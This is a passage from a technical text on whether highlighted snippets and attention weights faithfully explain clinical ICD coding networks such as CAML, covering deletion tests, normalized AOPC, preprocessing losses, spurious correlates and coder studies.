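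$$s_\ell = 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.80 - 1.20 = 0.305$$

| Text the network reads | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole note | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Note without Q | 0.305 | 0.58 |
| Note without either mention | −0.49 | 0.38 |
| Q alone | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The third row assumes that the next-best activations of filters 2 and 3 are 0.1. Deleting Q alone lowers the probability by only 0.02 (its comprehensiveness), but deleting both mentions of the condition lowers it by 0.22. The network used the condition's name, which it took from Q. The drop can therefore be small even when the snippet is faithful, because the note repeats the same evidence elsewhere.

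In general, if the deletion creates no new windows, the score of a max-pooling network falls by

$$\sum_{j\,:\,a_j \in r} \beta_{\ell,j}\,(v_j - v'_j)$$

where the sum covers the filters that peaked in the snippet and $v'_j$ is each filter's highest activation in the rest of the note. This equals the snippet's contribution only if all the $v'_j$ are zero. For Q, the contribution is 0.99 and the fall in score is 0.085.

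Deletion can also change which snippet looks most important. Suppose filter 1, which peaked at "followed by renal team", has no activation above 0.05 anywhere else in the note. Deleting that snippet would lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.47, far more than deleting Q would, although Q contributed more to the score. Contributions show where the score came from, but not how far the probability would fall without a given snippet, which is what deletion measures.

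A developer can detect repeated evidence without deleting anything, because the table of activations already contains each filter's second-highest activation. If that activation is nearly as high as the maximum and the two passages have the same meaning, the test should remove both together.

The last row of the table assumes that filters 1 and 4 don't respond to Q. The probability then rises when the network reads Q alone, and sufficiency is −0.13. It rises because the input no longer includes "sodium within normal limits", which had lowered the probability. By this measure the snippet is more than sufficient, even though it omits the text with the largest effect on the score.

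### Deletion tests on coding networks

Li and colleagues ran both tests on CAML, PLM-ICD and LAAT. LAAT reads the note with a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, and then applies per-label attention. They trained each model on four datasets, pairing MIMIC-III with ICD-9 codes and MIMIC-IV with ICD-10 codes, each with either the full code set or the 50 most frequent codes. They then ranked the tokens by attention weight, either kept only the top-ranked tokens or removed them, and ran the trained models on the altered notes.

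They measured the change in accuracy against the hospital's codes rather than the change in each code's probability. The table gives CAML's results in percent for the 200 tokens with the most attention. "Precision at 8" is the share of the model's eight highest-ranked codes that are correct.

| Dataset | Measure | Whole note | Only top 200 kept | Top 200 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, all codes | Precision at 8 | 70.8 | 45.7 | 33.0 |
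| MIMIC-IV, all codes | Precision at 8 | 66.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| MIMIC-III, 50 codes | Micro-F1 | 64.0 | 37.9 | 9.7 |
| MIMIC-IV, 50 codes | Micro-F1 | 71.2 | 64.5 | 15.0 |

On MIMIC-III with all codes, removing about 13% of the text reduced CAML's precision by more than half. The main results don't compare this with removing random tokens, but the appendix allows a similar comparison. Deleting the 10% of tokens with the least attention (that is, keeping the 90% with the most) lowered precision only to 63.5, while deleting the 10% with the most attention lowered it to 35.3. CAML's attention therefore separates text that matters to its predictions from text that matters less.

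The MIMIC-IV results for all codes are harder to trust. CAML's precision was 24.0 without the top 2,000 tokens but only 13.0 without the top 80%, although the second deletion left about three times as much text. Some of these numbers may come from different training runs. For the 50-code sets, Li and colleagues plot precision among the top five codes. On MIMIC-IV, that measure falls from 63.5 to 49.8 even when CAML keeps 96% of the text, while micro-F1 falls only from 71.2 to 69.5. Precision was probably calculated differently for the whole notes and the altered ones, so the table uses micro-F1 for the 50-code sets.

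Even the clearer results are weak evidence about any single displayed snippet. Two hundred tokens are about as long as fourteen of Mullenbach and colleagues' fourteen-word snippets, so the network may have relied on the 200 as a group but hardly at all on the few ranked highest.

Accuracy is also an indirect measure of reliance. Deleting the highlighted words could lower a code's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing precision, as long as the code stays among the top eight. If the network proposed a wrong code because of those words, deleting them may remove the error and raise precision, which would lower the comprehensiveness score even though the highlight was faithful. About 29% of CAML's top eight codes are wrong on MIMIC-III, so this could happen fairly often. Measuring the change in each proposed code's probability, whether or not the code is correct, would avoid both problems.

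LAAT and PLM-ICD needed far less text than CAML. On MIMIC-III, keeping only the top 200 tokens lowered LAAT's precision from 74.4 to 65.6 and PLM-ICD's from 73.1 to 66.9. Removing the top 10% of tokens instead lowered LAAT's precision to 23.7 but PLM-ICD's only to 46.9. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes PLM-ICD better at finding relevant information in the remaining text. If so, PLM-ICD lost less precision because it used other evidence, as with the second mention of hyponatremia, and the smaller loss doesn't show that its attention is less faithful than LAAT's.

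The LAAT results also show how far faithfulness and plausibility can differ. On MIMIC-IV, LAAT's highlights had a token F1 of only 7.2% against the annotators' marks, even when matching words anywhere in the note counted. Yet removing its top 200 tokens from the notes lowered precision from 69.0 to 18.7. Much of what LAAT relied on was evidently text that no annotator had marked.

### The dispute over attention

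The argument about whether attention weights explain predictions began outside clinical coding, in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers, mostly recurrent networks, including two trained on MIMIC notes to recognize diabetes and types of anemia. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the effect of leaving the word out, and usually found only a weak correlation. They also often found very different attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. They argued that attention can't be the reason for a prediction if the network would make the same prediction while attending to other words.

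CAML's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a note has three positions where $\beta_\ell \cdot h_n$ is 3, 1 and −1, and the attention weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With a bias of 0, the score is 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.0. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give the same score, 1.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.0, but the position that had the most attention now has none.

Wiegreffe, who had also worked on CAML, and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights from outside, one prediction at a time, whereas a real network computes its attention with the same parameters for every text. In the example, the weights 0.5, 0 and 0.5 would matter only if some trained network produced them. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention, which proved harder than altering the weights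 of single predictions. They also gave the original attention weights to a simpler network that read each word separately. This network performed better with those weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights carried information about the words.

The two papers also disagree about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace expect it to rule out alternatives, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that a prediction can have several explanations. On the second view, an explanation of one network can still be true if another network reaches the same answer differently. A coder who asks why the installed system proposed a code is asking about that system's network. But the second view doesn't make attention faithful. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, summarize Wiegreffe and Pinter as arguing that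 CAML's attention is generally plausible, even if it is sometimes unfaithful to the model's decision.

Later results support parts of both papers. The tests by Serrano and Smith and by Liu and colleagues count against attention weights as explanations, but the deletion results for CAML on MIMIC-III would be hard to explain if its attention had nothing to do with its predictions. Researchers now commonly treat attention as one of several ways to rank words, and test the ranking on each model. Whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the network, the task and the standard used to judge explanations.

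For networks like CAML, developers can avoid part of the dispute by ranking positions by their contributions instead of their attention weights. This avoids highlighting words that have little effect on the score or move it in the wrong direction. It doesn't solve the problem of repeated evidence or show whether another training run would have used different words.

### Which objections apply to max pooling?

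A max-pooling network has no attention weights, so there are no alternative weights to search for. Once the network has computed the activations, each filter's maximum and the window it comes from are fixed. Another training run could still produce different filters, but the result would be a different network.

The comparison with gradients comes out well too. The score's rate of change with respect to an activation is

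$$\frac{\partial s_\ell}{\partial h_{n,j}} = \begin{cases} \beta_{\ell,j} & \text{if } n = a_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Multiplying this gradient by the activation and summing over the filters gives exactly the window's contribution $c_{\ell,n}$, so the two methods always give the same result in a network with one linear layer after the pooling. Mullenbach and colleagues' output-weight rule uses the gradient alone, so it has a weakness similar to that of raw attention weights.

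In the recurrent networks that Jain and Wallace studied, and in PLM-ICD, high attention on a word may reflect text elsewhere in the document. Convolutional filters avoid this problem, whether attention or max pooling follows them.

The comparison with leaving words out does apply to max pooling, as Q's deletion showed, and so does the question of how much of the score one snippet accounts for. An exact decomposition may divide the score among hundreds of windows, while the display shows only one. If the top window contributed 0.3 to a total of 4.0, the display correctly shows the largest contribution but leaves more than 90% of the score unexplained. Showing each snippet's share of the positive contributions would let readers see how much is missing.

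### Does the highest activation matter?

All of this assumes that a filter's highest activation is the one worth tracing. Madasu and Rao (2019) questioned that assumption in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*. In a standard convolutional text classifier, they replaced each filter's highest activation with its $n$th highest, for different values of $n$. On five datasets of reviews, questions and other sentences, accuracy rose and fell with no clear pattern as $n$ grew. They concluded that the size of an activation had no apparent correlation with its importance for the task.

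The paper doesn't specify whether they trained a new network for each $n$, which affects how to interpret this result. If they did, training would have adapted the filters to whichever value the pooling passes on, so a network trained with $n = 3$ could have learned filters whose third-highest activation is informative. The result would then show that designs other than max pooling can work, but not that a network trained with max pooling makes predictions without relying on its maxima, since its output layer receives no other activations.

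If they instead trained one network with max pooling and changed $n$ only afterwards, the result would be much stronger evidence against the snippets showing what the network relied on. The network would predict about as well using activations from other windows, so there would be no good reason to single out the window with the maximum. Even then, the loss at $n = 2$ could be small because the second-highest activation came from another mention of the same thing.

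Retraining seems more likely, because Madasu and Rao describe the choice of $n$ as a change to the architecture. They describe filter width the same way in a companion experiment, and changing it requires new training. Jacovi and colleagues' threshold test is better evidence of what a network relied on, because they altered the pooled values of networks that were already trained.

Madasu and Rao also counted which words max pooling selected in movie-review sentences that a network with one-word filters had misclassified. In "it is also stupider", nearly half or more of the selections went to "is". In a sentence about films on "the disintegration of families", almost none went to "disintegration". They blame max pooling, because the words that should have decided the sentiment were rarely selected. But they counted how many filters selected each word, which doesn't measure how much the word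 contributed to the prediction. And since the network misclassified both sentences, a highlighted "is" may be implausible as evidence of sentiment but still accurately show why the prediction failed.

### What deletion does to the text

A network is trained on ordinary notes, so a note with words deleted may be unlike anything in its training data. Its prediction may then change because the text is strange, not because the deleted words were important. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, list this among the main criticisms of deletion tests.

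Deletion causes a specific problem for convolutional networks because it brings together words that were apart. Suppose a note reads "treated for hyponatremia on admission renal failure resolved". Cutting out "hyponatremia on admission" leaves "treated for renal failure resolved", so a four-word filter is now applied to "treated for renal failure", a phrase the doctor never wrote. With max pooling, a single window like this can change the filter's output.

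Scattered deletions disturb more of the note. If one deletes 10% of the tokens at random, a ten-word window stays intact with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. This may partly explain why CAML lost 7 points of precision on MIMIC-III when Li and colleagues removed the 10% of tokens with the least attention. Some of those tokens may also have been evidence for other codes.

Replacing words instead of deleting them keeps the rest of the text in place. Edin and colleagues used the mask token with which many transformers are pretrained. CAML has no such token, but its preprocessing replaces rare words with a placeholder, so the placeholder already appears in the ordinary notes used for training. A long run of placeholders would still be unusual. With max pooling, one can also leave the text unchanged and exclude the snippet's windows from the pooling, which gives each filter's highest activation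 outside the snippet.

Another possible remedy is to retrain the network on the altered texts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, describes both tests that do this and tests that query the model on altered texts without retraining it. A retrained network has been trained on texts with gaps, so the gaps no longer distort the result by being unfamiliar. But the test then measures whether the remaining text contains enough information for some network to learn the task, not whether the original network relied on the deleted words. The experiment with the $n$th-highest activation has the same weakness if it involved retraining.

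### Comparing one network with another

Many studies delete words step by step and average the results, so that the score doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off. The average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a text with $N$ words, ranked from most to least important by the explanation, it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } i \text{ words})\big]$$

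where $f$ is the model's output. This is the comprehensiveness version. The sufficiency version deletes the least important words first.

Edin and colleagues show that even perfect explanations can get different scores. They take two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. One has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1.0, and because they are linear, each weight is the exact contribution of its input. Deleting the first model's inputs one by one, from most to least important, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies on fewer inputs.

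Their next example closely resembles repeated mentions in a note. One model adds 0.7 if either of two inputs is present and 0.3 if either of two others is present. Deleting one input of a pair has no effect, so no ranking can score above 0.60. Another model needs both inputs of each pair, and its best possible score is 0.925. A network that can use either of two pieces of evidence will therefore tend to have lower comprehensiveness than one that needs both, however accurate the explanations are.

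Trained models differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the highest AOPC that any ranking could reach was around 0.3 for one transformer and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

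Rescaling often changed which model appeared most faithful. The rank correlation between model rankings before and after rescaling was as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness on news articles and 0.43 for sufficiency on movie reviews. Rankings of explanation methods within one model were much more stable, with correlations of 0.81 or higher on all five datasets. So deletion scores are reasonably safe for choosing between two ways of extracting snippets from the same CAML model, but not for deciding whether CAML's snippets are more faithful than PLM-ICD's. Edin and colleagues also warn against using these scores to compare copies of one architecture trained with different random seeds.

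Li and colleagues used single cut-offs instead of the full average, but the same causes affect their comparison of the three coding models. To normalize it, one would have to find the limits, which takes about $B \times N^2$ runs of the model, where $B$ is the number of candidate rankings that the search keeps at each step and $N$ is the number of words. With $B = 5$ and a note of 1,500 words, that is about 11 million runs for one code. The texts in the experiments were much shorter, with a median of at most 132 words, and on one dataset the limits did not settle until $B = 1{,}000$. A small convolutional network runs quickly, and deleting whole phrases instead of words would reduce the number of runs, but normalizing for every code in a hospital's notes would still be infeasible.

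### Measures that disagree

Studies that report faithfulness can measure different things. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines comprehensiveness for a fixed number of top-ranked inputs, while *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) averages it over the top 10% to 50% of tokens. Other measures count only changes in the predicted class, not smaller changes in probability. With a threshold of 0.5, deleting Q from the hyponatremia note would count as no change, but deleting both mentions would remove the code.

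Some measures test the scores an explanation assigns to words instead of which words it selects. One is infidelity, which measures how poorly the scores match changes in the model's output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines it alongside sufficiency and comprehensiveness and notes that these criteria disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly describes the definitions in use as not equivalent. One definition only checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a neutral input, so methods designed to produce scores that add up this way pass trivially.

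The contributions in the worked example pass this check, since they add up exactly to the score of 0.39. But deleting Q lowers the score by only 0.085, so Q's contribution of 0.99, if read as a prediction of that drop, is too high by 0.905. Q also has almost no comprehensiveness and better than perfect sufficiency. All of these results are correct. The checks compare the explanation with different things, and the note's second mention of hyponatremia is enough to make their results differ.

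Repeated evidence can even make a test of word importance impossible to satisfy. Edin and colleagues consider a test that requires the summed importance of any group of words to equal the drop in output when that group is deleted. Suppose either of two words is enough for an output of 1. Deleting one changes nothing, so each word's importance must be 0. But deleting both lowers the output by 1, so the two importances must also add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0.

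Outside the deletion tests, Wood-Doughty and colleagues use "faithful" for a simple model that reproduces another model's outputs. They trained linear models to imitate a version of CAML and call the result quite faithful. Agreement was 0.995 out of 1 by micro-AUC, which measures how well the imitation ranks the codes CAML proposed above those it didn't, but only 0.416 by micro-F1, which compares the final lists of codes. They attribute low F1 scores partly to the imitation's outputs not being proper probabilities. Even perfect agreement on the codes wouldn't show that the two models used the same words, since "metformin" and "diabetes" often occur in the same notes.

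Deletion measures can also favor explanation methods that resemble them. A method that ranks words by how much the probability falls when each one is removed has an advantage on comprehensiveness because the test does nearly the same thing, so a high score may reflect this similarity. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. For a max-pooling snippet, it would be useful to report its exact contribution, its share of the total, and the effects of deleting it alone, deleting it with similar passages, and deleting random passages of the same length.

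## What influences a code without appearing in any snippet?

A highlight can only show words that are in the note, and a deletion test can only remove them. A code may also depend on what the doctor left out, on words far from the highlighted ones, or on a pattern in the training data.

### A cause that nobody recorded

ICD-9 code 285.9, "anemia, unspecified", applies when the note reports anemia but gives no cause. More than 50 other codes combine anemia with a specific cause, such as 285.1 for acute blood loss, so the word "anemia" can't distinguish 285.9 from them.

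SWAM had zero precision on this code with both 50 and 500 filters. Its developers attributed the failure to the difficulty models have in inferring anything from what a note omits, which they consider a blind spot of all current machine learning.

Negative output weights can represent the rule, so that claim is too strong. Suppose a max-pooling network has one filter for "anemia" and another for phrases like "due to blood loss". For code 285.9, the first filter has an output weight of 2.0, the second has −3.0, and the bias is −0.5.

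| Note | "Anemia" filter | Cause filter | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia, no cause given | 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −3.0 × 0 = 0 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Anemia due to blood loss | 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −3.0 × 0.9 = −2.7 | −1.4 | 0.20 |

This network codes both notes correctly. The snippet for 285.9 would be "anemia" in either note, although the two predictions differ only because of the cause filter. In the first note that filter's activation is zero, so there is nothing to highlight.

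SWAM may have failed for more ordinary reasons. Most of the codes for specific anemias can't have been among the 50 codes in the experiment, so training did little to make the filters detect particular causes of anemia. The hospital's coders may also have used 285.9 inconsistently.

The same problem affects other "unspecified" codes. *Effective Convolutional Attention Network for Multi-label Clinical Document Classification* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its network, EffectiveCAN, with a snippet for 585.9, "chronic kidney disease, unspecified". The snippet comes from a sentence about chronic renal dysfunction, which supports the disease. But the code is "unspecified" because no stage is recorded, and no snippet can show that a stage is missing.

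Better snippet extraction can't show the influence of text that is missing from the note. A program could display a sentence such as "no cause of anemia found" when the filters with strongly negative weights for 285.9 (anemia, unspecified) have activations near zero. To check that the absence matters, a developer could add "due to chronic blood loss" to the note and see whether the probability of 285.9 falls.

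### Text that the network never received

CAML's preprocessing drops every token without a letter, so "sodium 128" (low) and "sodium 140" (normal) both become "sodium". The network therefore can't use the value as evidence for hyponatremia, and someone reading the snippet can't tell that a value was removed.

Removing laboratory values does limited damage, since a value alone doesn't justify a diagnosis code, but some numbers are part of the diagnosis. "Type 2 diabetes" becomes "type diabetes", and "stage 3 chronic kidney disease" loses its stage, although ICD-9 has different codes for the two types and for each stage. Liu and colleagues kept the numbers from one to ten in EffectiveCAN's input for this reason.

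*Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (2022) describes a shorthand in which a minus sign after a symptom means the patient doesn't have it, as in "pale-". Preprocessing that strips punctuation would turn "pale-" into "pale", a positive finding.

The display can hide these losses. If it shows the passage from the original note, the coder sees "type 2 diabetes" and will naturally assume that the network used the "2", though preprocessing removed it. The coder also sees very rare disease names in full, while the network receives only the same placeholder that replaces a misspelled drug. Showing the processed text is uglier but more accurate because it leaves the gaps visible.

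Truncation removes whole passages from about a tenth of the discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, which are longer than CAML's limit of 2,500 tokens. In *ICD Coding from Clinical Text Using Multi-Filter Residual Convolutional Neural Network*, Li and Yu (2019) tried limits from 2,500 to 6,500 tokens with MultiResCNN, a deeper network. Micro-F1 stayed between 0.557 and 0.566, and they judged the differences insignificant.

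An overall score isn't a sensitive test, though, because if a tenth of the notes are affected, a 5-point gain on those notes would raise the total by only about half a point. The limit matters more where records are longer. In a Dutch dataset that averages almost 5,000 tokens per hospital stay, Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 2,500 to 3,500 tokens, and F1 on the 50 most frequent codes rose from 0.790 to 0.822.

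MIMIC-III summaries usually list the discharge diagnoses near the end, so truncation can remove the statement a coder would look for. The snippet then has to come from an earlier passage, which may be weaker evidence for the code.

Other evidence is in documents that these networks don't read. In MDACE, Cheng and colleagues found only 28.5% of the professional-fee evidence in discharge summaries, compared with 37.4% in physicians' notes and 22.8% in radiology reports. For procedure codes, coders can accept evidence only from an operative or procedure note. A network that reads only the discharge summary therefore has to predict procedures from text that a coder couldn't accept as evidence, even if the highlighted snippet looks convincing.

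No extraction rule can recover text that the network didn't receive, but developers can change the preprocessing or add documents. A display could also gray out that text.

### Words outside the window

In a network with one convolutional layer, an activation depends only on the words in its window. Suppose a note reads "Family history: notable for early coronary disease, stroke, hypertension and type 2 diabetes". After preprocessing removes the "2", a ten-word window ending at "diabetes" starts at "notable", just after the heading. A four-word window contains only "hypertension and type diabetes", and its activation would be the same if that phrase appeared in the patient's own list of diagnoses.

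Negations cause similar errors. A negation word may be far from the term it applies to, or it may apply to only part of a list, as in "no abdominal pain, abrasion on leg", an example from *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*. Other mentions are hypothetical, such as "to rule out osteopenia". Dates are a worse problem because the network never receives the year in an entry like "pneumonia 2009", so an old illness looks like a current one.

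In these cases the snippet lacks context that the coder needs but the network didn't use. The heading or date had no effect on that window, so leaving it out doesn't hide an influence. Showing more of the note gives the coder the missing context, but the display should mark which words were in the window. Otherwise, a coder who sees the family history heading next to the highlight may assume that the network used it.

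Deeper networks are different because they stack convolutions. A filter in the second layer slides over the first layer's activations instead of over words. If both layers have width 3, each second-layer activation combines three neighboring windows of three words, which together cover five words. For $L$ layers with widths $k_1, \dots, k_L$, the number of words behind one activation is

$$R = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (k_i - 1)$$

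MultiResCNN has six parallel branches with filter widths from 3 to 25, and each branch stacks three convolutions of the same width. One activation in the widest branch can depend on $1 + 3 \times 24 = 73$ words. EffectiveCAN stacks four layers with widths 13, 13, 9 and 9, so one activation can depend on 41 words.

*Dilated Convolutional Attention Network for Medical Code Assignment from Clinical Text* (2020) widens the range differently, with filters that skip words. A layer whose filters read every $d$th word adds $(k_i - 1)\,d$ words to the range instead of $k_i - 1$. Three layers of width 3 with steps of 1, 2 and 4 would cover 15 words instead of 7.

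These numbers are upper limits. In MultiResCNN's widest branch, 469 routes through the three convolutions connect the middle word to the activation, but only one connects the outermost word. Distant words probably have less effect on average, although training can make a particular distant word important.

EffectiveCAN has no such limit, because each of its layers also rescales the activations using the whole note. It averages each filter's activations over all positions, passes the averages through two small layers, and obtains a factor $e_j$ between 0 and 1 for each filter:

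$$\tilde{h}_{n,j} = e_j\, h_{n,j}, \qquad e = \sigma\big(W_2\, \mathrm{relu}(W_1 \bar{h} + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ contains the averages, and $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned. If $e_j$ is 0.9 in one note and 0.3 in another, the rescaled activation for "hyponatremia on admission" is three times as high in the first note, even if the surrounding sentences are identical.

Liu and colleagues explain each code with a few words around the position that has the most attention in any layer. The network used a wider span of text centered on those words. If it correctly discounted a diagnosis because of a family history heading 15 words earlier, the snippet wouldn't include the heading.

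The extra context probably improves accuracy somewhat. On validation notes, Li and Yu measured a micro-F1 of 0.508 for a single layer of nine-word filters, 0.545 for a single layer with six different widths, and 0.561 for the full MultiResCNN. Most of the gain came from using several widths rather than from stacking layers.

For a single layer, showing the full, correctly aligned window is enough. For stacked layers, tracing the score back to individual words can find a distant heading. The rescaling factors in EffectiveCAN depend a little on every word in the note, so a short highlight necessarily omits most of their influence.

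### Phrases that accompany the disease

CAML's snippet for systolic heart failure was about a leaking mitral valve, and the physician didn't mark it as informative. A weak heart muscle can stretch and cause such a leak, and a severe leak can weaken the muscle, so the two often occur together. But many patients with a leaking valve don't have systolic heart failure.

The note also contained the direct statement "systolic dysfunction", which the logistic regression selected and the physician rated highly informative. CAML gave more attention to the valve, but the direct statement may still have contributed more to the score.

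EffectiveCAN's example snippet for code 934.1, a foreign body in a main bronchus (one of the two large airways), is about "percutaneous tracheostomy tube placement". Liu and colleagues present this as different wording with a similar meaning, but doctors insert a tracheostomy tube into the windpipe on purpose, while the code is for something like an inhaled object. The network more likely learned that patients with this code often need help breathing.

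Correlates can also cause false predictions. *PheME* (2023), which predicts diseases from several kinds of hospital data, reports a manual review of false positives. Some patients had only a symptom or risk factor, such as shortness of breath for asthma or cardiac fibrillation for heart failure. Others had died, and the model apparently predicted dementia or heart failure from end-of-life events.

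A correlation in the training data doesn't prove that a model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for attributes associated with a label, then tests which of them the classifier relies on.

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with social histories from MIMIC-III in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*. They asked language models whether each patient used drugs, and counted how often a model reported drug use that the note didn't support. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, prompted without examples, and for an 8-billion-parameter version that they trained on such notes.

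| Notes | Llama 70B | Llama 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Patient doesn't drink, or drinking unknown | 28.8% | 12.2% |
| Patient drinks or used to drink | 66.2% | 32.4% |
| Same notes as above, alcohol mentions removed | 55.2% | 26.9% |

Removing the mentions of drinking lowered the error rate in both models, so the models relied on them. But it closed less than a third of the gap between drinkers and other patients. The remaining difference may come from mentions of smoking or from other differences in the notes. A snippet that included the patient's drinking habits would make this reliance easy to spot, but it wouldn't reveal whatever causes the rest of the gap.

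A single common word can also affect a prediction. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked a language model whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, and changed only the word for the patient's gender in the prompt. The share of answers that changed ranged from 9.7% to 53.5% depending on the disease, and was 35.1% for diabetes and highest for hypertension. Some answers may have changed because the prompt contradicted a "he" or "she" in the note. Even so, a display that highlighted "history of hypertension" would have looked convincing although the answer depended partly on the gender word.

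These experiments used language models, so the rates don't apply to CAML. In *A Novel Method to Metigate Demographic and Expert Bias in ICD Coding*, Zhang and Wang (2024) argue that coding models can also learn spurious links to demographic factors, and propose a correction based on counterfactual reasoning.

Some correlates, such as where a note came from, aren't phrases. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, studied classifiers that pick up traces of a note's source, such as local abbreviations. In one test, they trained a classifier to predict deaths from MIMIC-III notes from two sources. They selected the training notes so that deaths were four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed the ratio for testing. Accuracy fell to 37% in the worst of the four combinations of source and outcome, which is worse than guessing. Balancing the training data raised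 it only to 47%.

Tan and colleagues created this imbalance deliberately, so their test shows what can happen but not how often it does. The training notes in MIMIC-III all come from one hospital, but staff on different wards treat different diseases and may write differently. A network could learn to treat a ward's writing style as evidence for the diseases common there.

Better extraction can reveal a correlate concentrated in one phrase, just as using contributions would reveal "metformin". The highlight still wouldn't show whether the network treats the phrase as a statement of the disease or as something that usually accompanies it, because a filter computes both in the same way. If the correlate is a style spread over the whole note, no short highlight can show it.

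### Codes that the network didn't propose

A coder normally sees snippets only for proposed codes. In Mullenbach and colleagues' results, CAML's 15 highest-ranked codes included 8.4 correct ones on average, about half as many as a typical note has. Good snippets for those codes would give the coder no information about the correct codes left out of the 15.

A program can also show codes that scored just below the threshold, each with its snippet. This doesn't help when the network has no basis for a code, and some codes have no passage in the note to find. Coding guidelines require a code for the place where an injury happened, even though nothing in the note may prompt the coder to look for it. Yock and colleagues traced the injury and external-cause codes that their language-model agents missed, and found that for 83% of the missed place codes, the agent's searches of the coding manuals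 had never returned the right code.

Motzfeldt and colleagues examined the evidence for codes that their system missed. Much of it consisted of modifiers rather than names of active diseases. Interpreting these modifiers required expanding abbreviations, working out when something happened, or classifying the context.

A coder may also want to know why the network chose one code over a similar one. Each code in CAML has its own score and threshold test, so similar codes don't compete directly, but one can compare their contributions. For codes $a$ and $b$:

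$$s_a - s_b = (b_a - b_b) + \sum_n (c_{a,n} - c_{b,n})$$

Here $c_{a,n}$ is the contribution of position $n$ to code $a$. In this made-up example, the network proposes 428.20 (systolic heart failure) but not 428.0 (congestive heart failure):

| Source of the score | 428.20 | 428.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "congestive heart failure" | 1.6 | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| "systolic dysfunction on echo" | 1.1 | −1.0 | 2.1 |
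| Bias | −2.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Total | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

The usual snippet for 428.20 would be "congestive heart failure", because it contributes the most, but that phrase supports 428.0 even more strongly. The network scored 428.20 higher because of "systolic dysfunction on echo". A rule that selects the phrase with the largest difference in contribution between the two codes would display this one instead. Better extraction can solve this case, provided the coder names the alternative code. The biases also affect the result, but they have no position in the note.

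Missed codes are hard to count because the hospital's own lists are incomplete. *Dynamically Extracting Outcome-Specific Problem Lists from Clinical Notes with Guided Multi-Headed Attention* (2020) describes a manual check of a model's 50 most confident "false positives". The patient had the problem in 74% of them, although the reviewers didn't necessarily follow ICD coding rules. A network trained on such lists can learn to leave out conditions that the hospital's coders often omitted. If both the coder and the network omit a condition, the omission counts as correct in the evaluation.

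## Can people use snippets to judge or correct a model?

A coder can use a snippet to find the relevant passage faster or to decide whether a suggested code is correct. A developer can use snippets to discover that a network predicts correct codes for the wrong reasons.

To save the coder a search, a snippet only has to be plausible, like the history line in the earlier diabetes example.

Plausibility is also mostly enough for checking a code, because the coder can look for the provider's statement in the snippet and the text around it. How the network reached its answer matters only if the coder treats the snippet as a sign that the network is reliable, for example by accepting a code without reading further because the network seems to have found the diagnosis. Rejecting a code because of a poor snippet is also risky, since the note may support the code elsewhere.

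A snippet has to be faithful to reveal a fault in the network. In the diabetes example, only the snippet "metformin" would show a developer that the network relied on a drug name.

### Coders who work with suggested codes

Suggested codes can help coders even without highlighted text. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia*, had 15 coders in Norway and Sweden code 20 notes each, half of them with a list of five to seven suggested codes. The suggestions cut the median coding time on the longer notes by about two minutes, or 46%, but made no significant difference on the shorter ones. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on the longer notes and from 60% to 70% on the shorter ones, but neither change was significant. The tool covers only diseases of the digestive system, and the longer notes averaged 307 words, about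 a fifth of a typical MIMIC-III discharge summary, according to the paper's 2025 version.

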